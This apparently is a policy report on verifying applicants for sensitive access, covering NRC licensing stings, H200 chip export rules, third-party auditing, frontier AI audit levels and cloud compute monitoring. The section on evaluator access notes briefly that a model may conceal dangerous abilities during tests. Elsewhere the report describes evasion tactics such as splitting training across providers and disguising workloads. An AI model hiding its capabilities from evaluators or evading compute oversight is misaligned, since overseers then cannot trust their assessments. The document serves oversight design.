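In its statement on the test, the NRC (2007) promised to visit new applicants for these materials or make them appear in person. It did not dispute that a false acceptance had happened, but it did dispute the danger, comparing the radiation from the supposed bomb to that from a CAT scan of the chest and stomach. Kutz and colleagues pointed out that the quantity fell into category 3 on the international scale, meaning it could permanently injure someone who handled it for some hours.

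By the time of the 2016 report, site visits had become part of the process. The investigators leased vacant space for three companies and did not try to make it look like a working business. Officials who asked searching questions during their visits stopped two of the applications. In the third case, according to GAO, the official accepted the company's assurances without examining key aspects of the business, and so was still relying on the applicant's word despite the visit.

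The investigators used that one licence and an altered copy to get offers from two suppliers for category 3 quantities, according to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. Together these added up to a category 2 quantity, which is more dangerous and more strictly controlled. The tactic resembles splitting a training run among cloud providers to stay below a compute threshold.

For the 2022 report, the investigators tested only the purchase. Suppliers of category 3 material had to check that a buyer was licensed, but they could do so by obtaining a copy of the licence. Two US suppliers accepted a forged copy and shipped the material, which the investigators refused on delivery. A foreign supplier instead contacted the state regulator, the supposed issuer of the licence, although US rules did not require this and the supplier stood to lose a sale. The regulator recognised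 the forgery, which the two US suppliers had not detected by reading the document, and alerted the FBI.

NRC officials told GAO that they could order suppliers to make such calls immediately but did not see enough reason to. When setting security requirements, the NRC considers deaths and injuries from radiation but not the cost of evacuating and cleaning a city. It reminded licensees of the existing rules and began work on a stricter one, but in March 2024 the commissioners split two to two and the proposal failed. In March 2026 GAO still listed both of its 2022 recommendations as open. The NRC had postponed work on security features for its licences and expected to finish testing them in early 2027.

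GAO did not choose these few cases at random, so we can't use them to estimate how often document review fails. They do show that trained officials can approve a company that has no business at all. Site visits may be a less effective remedy for AI. An empty warehouse is strong evidence against a company that claims to store radioactive machines, but an empty office is much weaker evidence against a software firm whose staff work from home.

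### Whether signing makes people more honest

A signature might still be useful if it made people more truthful when filling in the form. *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* (Young, 2025) describes an experiment by Janis Zickfeld and colleagues that tested this on more than 21,000 people in the UK and the US. Participants earned money from an online task and then reported their income, on which they owed 35% tax. They could lie without repercussions, but the tax went to the Red Cross, so lying had a visible cost to others.

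In one study, researchers asked most participants to make one of 21 honesty oaths and compared them with a group that made none. Ten of the oaths made people report their income more honestly, and eleven had no effect. People who made no oath withheld 21% of the tax due, while those who made the most effective oath still withheld 11.6%, more than half as much.

Much of an oath's effect depended on its wording. The most effective oath referred directly to reporting income from that task, while general statements such as "I am an honest person" had no effect. Making people type certain oaths instead of ticking a box also helped, and placing the oath just before the report helped slightly. The researchers think specific wording makes it harder for people to justify a lie to themselves.

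That explanation suggests that grantors could easily improve application forms by putting a separate declaration beside each important question, such as "no company outside this list owns or controls the applicant", instead of one general promise at the end. But the experiment involved small sums and people who had not planned to deceive anyone before they arrived. A sentence on a form is less likely to deter someone who has set up a front company to obtain a restricted model.

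Isabel Thielmann, one of the researchers, says in the Max Planck Society's *Oath against tax evasion* that the results are difficult to generalise to real tax evasion. The researcher Makin interviewed for *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* also wanted to see the results repeated in other cultures and outside the laboratory.

Other experiments give weaker support. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found a small reduction in dishonesty across seven studies, but an increase in one of them. *Behavioral intervention to increase honest responses using pledges* reports a trial with 12,388 applicants to volunteer at the 2022 World Cup, which is closer to an access programme because the applicants wanted to be chosen. Applicants who received an honesty pledge claimed better English than those who did not, but among people who did not speak Arabic, the pledge made inflated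 claims about their Arabic less common. A grantor that added a pledge to its form could not safely assume that it would make every answer more accurate.

The best-known idea in this field was to move the signature from the bottom of a form to the top, so that people would think about honesty before answering. Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported in 2012 that this reduced lying in two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and in a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Governments around the world adopted the idea.

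Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, then ran six larger studies with 5,794 participants. The original paper's five authors were all on the team for the last study, which repeated their first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people and found that signing first had no effect on how many people cheated or by how much. Kristal and colleagues compared signing first with signing last, so their results don't show whether signing is better than not signing at all.

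They also posted the data from the insurance experiment. In 2021 the research blog Data Colada used those data to present strong evidence that someone had fabricated the mileage figures, though it could not tell from them who had done so. The supposed customers were as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and none had driven more than 50,000. People often round their mileage to the nearest hundred or thousand, but the new readings showed no sign of rounding. The journal retracted the paper in September 2021. *Clusterfake*, a later Data Colada post, also challenged the first laboratory study.

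Document review failed to catch the retracted paper. The paper was complete, mostly consistent and plausible enough that other researchers cited it hundreds of times over nine years. Readers could not have noticed that round numbers were missing, because this was visible only in the raw data. Detailed records are harder to fake convincingly than summaries, since real records contain patterns that a forger may not think to copy. A grantor reviewing a claim about security tests would therefore do better to ask for the logs than for a paragraph about the results, although a skilled forger could fake the logs too.

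### A deletion certificate and a chip exporter's papers

Facebook relied on signed statements after it learned in 2015 that Aleksandr Kogan, an academic who ran a personality quiz on its platform, had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook removed the quiz and demanded that the people who held the data certify that they had destroyed it. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica both certified that they had. In March 2018 Facebook suspended both from its platform, saying it had received reports that some of the data still existed. Cambridge Analytica maintained that it had deleted everything.

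Facebook sent forensic auditors to Cambridge Analytica's offices only after those reports, more than two years after it first learned of the transfer. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in April 2018 that Facebook had been mistaken to treat the matter as closed once it had the firm's assurance.

A promise of deletion is especially difficult to check on paper. The person signing it claims that no copy exists anywhere, including on a former employee's laptop, and may sincerely believe this and be wrong. Facebook had another reason to be cautious when it asked Cambridge Analytica and others to certify that they had deleted user data, because it already thought they had broken its rules. A developer that sends model weights to an outside evaluator would have the same difficulty checking a certificate that the evaluator had destroyed them.

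False papers have also helped people smuggle AI chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the department, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to misclassify the chips and hide their destination and recipients.

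The people who wanted to conceal the destination supplied the statements about it, so their forms might have agreed perfectly with one another. The department also said that Hsu and his company had received more than $50 million in transfers originating in China. Bank records of such transfers are much better evidence about the real buyer, because the exporter does not write them. But a chip seller or freight company does not normally see its customer's bank account, so it would have to ask how the customer was paying for the order and then confirm the answer.

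### Applications written with AI

Writing a good application used to take knowledge and effort, so the quality of the writing was a rough sign of the applicant's competence and commitment. A language model can now write a fluent research plan or security policy in minutes and check that the dates, names and figures in a file agree. The share of dishonest applicants that reviewers catch could therefore fall from 60% towards 20%.

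The most relevant evidence comes from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied applications on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for individual jobs. Before language models became widely available, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who tailored their applications to the job, but afterwards they were not. Using an economic model, Galdin and Silbert estimated that if written applications carried no information about ability, employers would hire workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

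These results concern workers' ability, not their honesty, and the hiring figures come from a simulation. No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI-written applications get more dishonest applicants past the reviewers of a compute or model-access programme. The effect is likely to be strongest where reviewers judge only prose, as in the UK's competition for supercomputer time. It should be weaker where they contact a client or look up an accreditation, because a language model cannot make the client confirm a nonexistent contract.

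Honest applicants also benefit from better writing. If AI assistance reduced the false refusal rate in the earlier example from 5% to 2%, reviewers would wrongly refuse about 20 honest applicants instead of 49. Many of those 29 extra approvals might go to small firms or to people writing in a second language. Banning AI assistance would remove this benefit, and a dishonest applicant would probably ignore the ban. Grantors would do better to give less weight to how well an application reads.

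### What a review of documents does achieve

Document review creates a record of what the applicant claimed and when. If a company states in March that it has no foreign parent, and the grantor discovers one in June, the grantor can ask whether the ownership changed or the March statement was false. Without the record, the company could say that nobody had asked. The questions need to elicit specific answers, because a vague answer gives the grantor little to compare with later events.

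A signed statement also gives the grantor or a prosecutor grounds to act if it proves false. In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime. A false answer to a private company may be a breach of contract, as it was under OpenAI's August 2026 terms. That breach can allow the grantor to withdraw access without proving that the applicant misused the model. Whether this deters applicants from lying depends on the penalty and the chance of being caught.

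The review also screens out careless applicants with little effort. A company that cannot say who will hold its login credentials, or that gives two different figures for its compute needs, may be honest and still not ready for access. Some dishonest applicants will also be careless, and refusing them at this stage leaves more time for the labor-intensive checks on everyone else.

Grantors can lose part of this benefit when they help applicants correct their files. Honest applicants deserve a chance to fix mistakes, but the same help shows dishonest ones which answer the reviewer wants. The NRC examiner in 2007 found a real gap in the application but asked only for a promise. If the examiner had asked for the office's address and the landlord's name, an honest company could have replied the same day, while the investigators would have had to invent two more facts that the NRC could check.

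## Independent evidence before access is granted

A grantor that wants evidence beyond the applicant's own documents can search a public register for almost nothing or pay an auditor more than a million dollars. The table lists kinds of evidence roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | How the applicant can still influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Public records | The company exists, and certain people own it on paper | Files many of the records itself |
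| References | A client hired the firm, or a hospital agreed to share its scans | Chooses whom to name |
| Interviews | Staff understand the plan and can explain how they carry it out | Chooses and prepares the staff |
| Site visits | The offices, equipment and physical security exist | Prepares the site if it knows the date |
| Laboratory tests | Hardware performs as described | May supply the samples or pick the laboratory |
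| Audits | Staff follow the safety plan | Often picks and pays the auditor |
| Direct testing of the system | A safeguard holds, or a model lacks a dangerous ability | Supplies the version for testing |

The independence of evidence depends less on its price than on who selected it, who paid for it and whether the applicant knew the check was coming. A telephone call to a client, on a number the grantor found itself, may be more independent than an expensive audit by a firm the applicant hired.

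Searching lists and registers is an easy way to get independent evidence about a developer, but it can miss military ties. The House Select Committee on China gives an example in a letter to the Commerce Department about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer that received technical support from Nvidia. At the time, DeepSeek was on no US blacklist, and the committee found nothing in the public record that marked it as a military contractor. The committee concludes that nobody can tell commercial and military entities apart in China, which is a broader claim than its example supports.

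### The January 2026 rule on H200 chips

The United States has tried to combine several of these kinds of evidence in one licence. On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful AI chip, to buyers in China and Macau.

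The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, including AMD's MI325X. TPP combines the number of operations a chip performs per second with their precision. To have an application considered on its merits, the exporter must supply evidence for a series of claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
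| The chips perform as described | A laboratory certificate for every shipment | An independent US laboratory |
| Sales to China will not delay US orders | A certification with supporting data | The exporter |
| China receives no more than half the processing power that US customers have received from the same product | Sales figures | The exporter |
| No military or weapons programme will use the chips | A confirmation | The exporter |
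| The buyer keeps prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely | A description of its KYC procedures | The buyer |
| The exporter has disclosed the intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places | A list | The buyer or another party to the sale |
| The site is physically secure | A description | The exporter |

The rule requires the laboratory to have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there, and be free of control by companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. The laboratory may not own a stake in any party to the sale or earn anything from the export beyond its testing fee. It can test a representative sample instead of every chip, but the laboratory itself chooses the sample from the batch, so the exporter cannot hand-pick the units. It then confirms that the chips' speed, memory and connections to other chips are at or below the figures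 in the application.

The exporter must send BIS the certificate before the chips leave the country. The exporter may receive its licence before the test if it has promised to have the test done. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and an exporter that used that laboratory loses access to the more favourable policy until it names another.

ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the policy applies only to exports from the United States. Exporters of foreign-made chips must therefore import them first and pay a 25% duty. This raises the price, but it also brings the chips into the United States, where a US laboratory can test them.

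### Testing the chip and testing the buyer

The laboratory's tests protect against an exporter that ships a stronger chip under an H200 label, which would be a serious breach because the whole policy depends on a performance ceiling. But the tests can't prevent a military laboratory from renting genuine H200s from the buyer. The buyer's screening of its customers therefore matters more for preventing misuse, yet the rule accepts much weaker evidence of that screening.

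The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its introduction that the buyer will employ "rigorous" KYC procedures, but the binding text only requires the exporter to obtain a description of those procedures and pass it on. If the buyer rents out computing time, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not give prohibited parties access, but the exporter may do this by asking the buyer ("through the ultimate consignee, if necessary").

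Part of this difference is unavoidable. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a chip's performance, whereas a new data centre may not yet have customers to screen. But many large buyers already rent out computing time. An independent checker could repeat the identity and ownership checks on a random sample of their existing customers. It could also try to open an account in the name of a company that should fail those checks, much as GAO's investigators did with radioactive materials. Both tests would show whether the buyer follows the procedures it describes, though neither would prove that it will act properly after delivery.

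BIS's rule allows for something like this. Under the rule, BIS "will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by any methods it considers appropriate, which could mean a visit to the buyer or a quick database search. The rule sets no minimum number of checks and does not require BIS to publish what it finds, so neither exporters nor the public can tell how likely a false certification is to be detected.

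BIS expected applicants to file 100 more applications a year and spend 28.3 more hours on them in total, or about 17 minutes each. That estimate covers filling in the general licence form and excludes BIS's own checks, but 17 minutes is too little time to investigate a cloud provider's customers. ArentFox Schiff expected collecting the information to be a much heavier burden for applicants.

### What happened to the licences

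Between December 2025 and May 2026, chip companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, or about 26%. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the figures in November, according to *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026).

The low approval rate does not show that BIS examined buyers closely. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Alibaba was approved for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it requested, while Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD were approved for all they requested. The cut to Alibaba's request looks more like a limit on volume than a judgement about the company, since BIS is unlikely to have approved 75,000 chips for a buyer it considered a military risk.

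BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent even though the Pentagon had put the company on its list of companies linked to China's military in January 2025. Alibaba, Baidu and BYD joined the list in June 2026, after their approvals. The January rule excludes military users and firms on the Entity List but does not mention the Pentagon's list, so the approvals did not necessarily break it. But Tencent's listing was evidence against the certification of non-military use, and it was free to consult, independent of the applicant and produced by another part of the same government.

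Officials may also have rushed their reviews. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Nvidia says that review and licensing took more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions. Both accounts could be true, because an application can wait for months and then be examined quickly.

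Reporters later carried out some of the simpler checks. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), which republishes a New York Times investigation, describes two companies that Commerce had cleared to build H200s into servers for other customers. New Matrix's listed office was an unfinished space in a Beijing industrial park, and the property managers had never heard of the firm. A reporter who visited Maginfra's address found a small locked room with a few empty desks.

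Corporate records suggested that companies on the Entity List might be behind New Matrix and Maginfra. Two of New Matrix's main owners appeared in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm added to the list in 2024. Analysts believed Maginfra was an offshoot of Inspur, which is also on the list and shared staff and patents with Maginfra.

These findings do not prove that any chips were diverted. New Matrix moved to the empty office only in the autumn, after its approval. When BIS reviewed the company, its address was a compound where thousands of firms are registered on paper, which is suspicious but common. BIS may also have had information that the reporters did not. But a company that assembles servers needs a workshop, and a visit before approval would at least have given BIS a reason to ask where the assembly took place.

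Few of the approved chips seem to have reached their buyers, so there has been little chance to see how well the buyers screen. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" so far. China then began issuing its own import licences case by case. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received limited deliveries in August, but most of their allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

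In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion in sales of licensed H200-family chips to China. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

Commerce has since changed the incentive to disclose customers. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows the data centre will provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, or more than 570 chips that each fall just under the January rule's ceiling. The new rule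 covers rented access in third countries, which the older export rules largely did not restrict.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule under which a supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers. An honest supplier therefore has a strong reason not to sell to a buyer that won't answer. The presumption is less effective against a buyer that gives false answers, because the supplier still has to find out whether they are true. The publication also describes new licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Commerce justified by the risk of diversion.

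### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The January rule requires the testing laboratory to have no stake in the sale but lets the exporter choose it. Exporters may stop choosing a laboratory that fails too many shipments. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

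Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors visited in three seasons, measured the plant's emissions and reported to the regulator. On paper, the system had strong safeguards. Auditors had to have technical qualifications and renew their certificates every two years. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

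But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300, which was often less than the cost of taking the measurements. Some auditors had apparently skipped the measurements. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it mostly filed them without acting.

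All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions entered the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency returned to a random 20% of the sites without warning and repeated the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew these back-checks could happen but not where.
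- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Near the end, the agency also made unannounced back-checks at a random sample of plants under the old system. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports with a second team's measurements from nearly the same time.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one, so the improvement cannot have come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

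Six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters and would now identify them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They found some evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped on its own, but that evidence did not come from random assignment. They also warn that the results may not hold in other industries or countries.

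The results carry over better to AI when a second team can repeat the measurement. A second laboratory can test the same H200s, and a second evaluator can rerun a test on the same version of a model, but an interview about whether managers take safety seriously is harder to repeat. Random assignment also needs a pool of competent auditors, and few organisations can currently assess a frontier model. Even with few auditors, a grantor could adopt central payment by charging applicants a fixed fee and hiring the auditor itself.

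### Levels of assurance for frontier AI

An audit of an AI company can range from three weeks of prompting its models to a permanent presence in its data centres. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit can tell how much confidence it deserves. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

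| Level | What the auditor does | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system for a few weeks or months, reviews selected documents and largely trusts the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months repeating some of the company's tests, sampling its logs and interviewing staff | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
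| AAL-3, high | Works with the company for years, with full access to its models and authority to examine anything | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Uses tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections to catch active deception | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

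The levels differ most in how much the auditor relies on the developer's word. In the earlier example, a developer claimed its test environment was isolated from the internet. An AAL-1 auditor would probably read the network design and ask the staff about it. An AAL-2 auditor would rely mainly on direct evidence, such as logs from a sample of tests, and could discover that engineers had left a connection open. An AAL-3 auditor could look at any of the developer's networks, including one the developer had not mentioned. An AAL-4 auditor would assume the developer might have forged the logs.

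Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if investment began soon.

For a grantor, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. AAL-1 adds evidence about what a model can do, because the auditor runs its own tests. It adds much less evidence for claims about the company's conduct than the word "audit" suggests. A grantor that receives an audit report should therefore check which statements the auditor verified and which it accepted from staff.

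The problem from Gujarat also remains at the levels now within reach, because Brundage and colleagues would let the audited company pay its auditor below AAL-3. At AAL-2 they rely on disclosed terms, auditors with several sources of income, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. Gujarat's old system had broadly similar safeguards, such as forced rotation, and they did not prevent false reports. Brundage and colleagues do call for urgent work on other payment models. They also propose a body to inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation, which might serve the same purpose as Gujarat's back-checks.

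An audit also goes out of date. The proposal would have each report state the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings would lapse when those conditions change. A grantor could do the same at no cost by limiting its approval to the model version and safeguards the auditor examined.

Because of their cost, audits make sense only for the few developers that want enormous amounts of compute or the right to release the most capable models. If a GPU hour costs $3, a 10,000-hour award from the UK's Gateway route is worth $30,000, a tenth of the cost of the cheapest audit. Even the largest award in the UK's open competition, at 1.4 million hours, would be worth about $4.2 million, and an AAL-2 audit would add roughly a quarter to that.

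### What evaluators need to see

Evaluators who test a model directly can draw only the conclusions their access supports. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time.

With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers. Better forms of this access also let them read the model's written reasoning, switch off the filters around the model, or use a version the developer has not trained to refuse. These options matter because a refusal can hide an ability that a determined user would find. Grey-box access adds some view of the model's internals and lets evaluators fine-tune it, or train it further on their own data. White-box access gives them the full internals, so they can alter the model's internal state and see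 how its behaviour changes.

Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but a model may still conceal one during tests. Deeper access also increases the risk that the developer's secrets leak. Charnock and colleagues think developers can mostly manage that risk by keeping the model on their own servers and limiting what each evaluator may do.

Information from the developer helps an evaluator interpret test results. If a model fails to design a pathogen, the evaluator would want to know whether the developer removed biology from its training data, whether it had a hidden instruction to refuse, and what the developer's own tests found. Developers sometimes share very little of this. In one evaluation, OpenAI told METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR had to take that statement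 on trust, so the outside evaluation relied in part on the developer's self-attestation.

The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but in 2025 Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or find out why a test failed. One kind of access also cannot fully replace another, since evaluators with complete documentation but only five days will not have time to read it.

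Charnock and colleagues combine the three into levels. AL1 means black-box access with minimal information and might suit a minor update. AL2 means grey-box access with substantial information, for a model considerably more capable than the last. AL3 means white-box access with comprehensive information, for a large jump in capability or a decision that depends on the result.

These are not the same as Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, and the two papers define "black-box" differently. Brundage and colleagues' lowest level includes access to logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next word, while Charnock and colleagues count logits as grey-box access. A grantor comparing two evaluations should therefore ask what the evaluators could see and do, and for how long, instead of relying on the label.

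### When the law requires an outside check

Most audits of frontier developers have been voluntary, but legislators have begun to consider whether to require them. Illinois's SB 315 concerns outside audits of these developers. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed requiring auditors to enrol with the state before conducting certain AI audits and allowing the public to report auditors' misconduct. Such a register would help grantors recognise disqualified auditors, but enrolment alone would not change who pays the auditors. Bills often change before they pass, so a grantor should confirm the current text and status of both before relying on them.

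For years the US Defense Department let contractors that handled its sensitive but unclassified information assess their own compliance with 110 security requirements. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme, many of them need a certificate from an accredited outside assessor instead. The certificate lasts three years, and a senior company official must affirm every year that the company still complies. Government assessors examine the contractors with the most sensitive work, while companies that handle only basic contract information still assess themselves.

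The department began putting these requirements into contracts on 10 November 2025, at first mainly as self-assessments. The second phase, set to start on 10 November 2026, makes outside certification a condition for many contracts. The gradual schedule gives assessors time to train staff, since a sudden requirement would have shut out sound contractors that could not get an appointment.

This approach would suit the security controls that AI companies now ask customers to attest to, because an assessor can check a login system or a device policy against a fixed list. It would suit claims about an AI model's behaviour less well, because no list comparable to these 110 requirements has been agreed for them. Contractors also choose and pay their assessors, as the plants in Gujarat did. The department forbids assessors to certify companies they have advised, but a contractor can still look for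 a lenient assessor.

### Checking a random sample

A grantor that cannot verify every application can thoroughly verify a random sample. If 5% of applications are false, the chance that 30 chosen at random are all sound is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so the grantor has about a 79% chance of finding at least one false application. Similarly, if 5% of a large batch of H200s were more powerful than labeled, the laboratory would have about the same chance of finding at least one of them by testing 30 chips at random.

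| Share of false files | 30 random checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |

The figures assume that a check always detects a false file. If checks detect only half of the false files, the chance of finding at least one when checking 30 files falls from 79% to 53%, assuming 5% of files are false. Checking fewer files thoroughly can therefore be more effective than checking many superficially.

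Checking a small sample also leaves most false files undetected. If 50 of 1,000 applications are false, 30 checks would on average expose one or two and miss more than 48. The grantor does learn how well its ordinary review works. If all 30 files are sound, it can be fairly confident that fewer than about 10% of the rest are false, which may be reassuring for small compute grants but not for the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

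Checking 30 of 1,000 applicants would not deter many of them, because each would face only a 3% chance of being checked. Auditors in Gujarat faced a 20% chance at each site, and each worked at several. To match that 20% rate, the grantor would have to check 200 applicants or concentrate its checks on those seeking the riskiest access.

Grantors usually catch more dishonest applicants per check by focusing on files that look suspicious. But if they verify only those files, as the NRC allowed its examiners to do in 2007, they never learn about the dishonest applicants they failed to suspect. Reserving even a few checks for files that reviewers have already passed would give grantors some chance of catching a well-prepared impostor.

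## Checking whether actual use matches the declaration

A grantor has to decide before it can see how the access will be used. It may have checked who owns a start-up and telephoned the hospital that promised it scans, but the start-up may not yet know exactly how it will use the access. The start-up could also run out of money later and rent its chips to a stranger. An applicant that meant to break its word from the start has good reason to wait until after approval.

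Once an applicant starts using its access, the grantor can compare that use with the declaration. A cloud provider can measure a customer's workload but usually isn't allowed to read its contents, while an AI company can read the requests that users send to its models. A chip exporter can't observe how a chip is used after delivery unless somebody visits the site or the chip transmits data back.

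### What a cloud provider can measure

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) examines what a provider can learn about a customer's work without looking at its code or data.

| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | How a customer could mislead the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | By faking much of it |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
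| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | By changing how the work runs, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine measurements | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | The same way |
| Content | Code, training data, settings | No | Does not arise, because the provider doesn't look |

A provider can use billing records to work out the largest job a customer could have run. Measurements of chip use and network traffic then help it guess what kind of job it was. In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little contact with the internet. A model that serves the public would instead receive outside requests all day, usually rising and falling with demand.

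Using records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at MIT, researchers trained software to distinguish ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that a commercial provider would do as well, because studies in this field have mostly used jobs that the researchers ran themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Even at 95% accuracy, a provider that checked 400 large customers a week would misjudge about 20 of them, and might report some honest ones to a regulator.

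They therefore suggest combining the software with a declaration. The provider asks the customer what a large job is for, checks whether the measurements fit, and investigates when they don't or when the software is unsure. This is easier than identifying a job without a declaration, because the provider only has to test one description. Checking is harder if the customer deliberately disguises the job.

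### A fine-tuning job that is 50,000 times too large

Suppose a customer says it will fine-tune an existing model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 100 million tokens of new data. Its bill then shows that it used 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for seven days.

An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second, or 989 teraFLOP, at the 16-bit precision common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the provider assumes that they reach 40% of that speed. Seven days are 604,800 seconds, so the total is:

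1,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 604,800 ≈ 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP

As a common rule of thumb, training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. The declared job, which trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, would therefore need 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The customer has rented about 50,000 times as much compute. Eight of its chips could have finished the job in 25 minutes, and all 1,000 could have trained a model of the same size from scratch on 5 trillion tokens during the rental.

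The estimate is rough. The total would halve if the chips reached only 20% of their top speed, and it could double if the customer used 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process about twice as fast. Both errors are far smaller than a factor of 50,000.

The customer may still have an innocent explanation, such as that it reserved far more chips than it needed and left most idle, or that it ran thousands of small experiments. The provider can test the first explanation without reading any content, because idle chips draw much less power than busy ones. The second is harder to rule out, although thousands of separate jobs should produce a different pattern of traffic from one job on 1,000 chips.

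A provider that only watched for the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have noticed nothing, because the customer's total is 2.4% of that threshold. The customer would have to run the same chips for about 42 weeks to reach it. Checking compute use against the declaration is much more sensitive than checking it against the threshold, if the customer had to state the size of the model and the data. But this check only covers the amount of compute, so it would miss a customer that used the declared amount for a different purpose.

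### Splitting the work between providers

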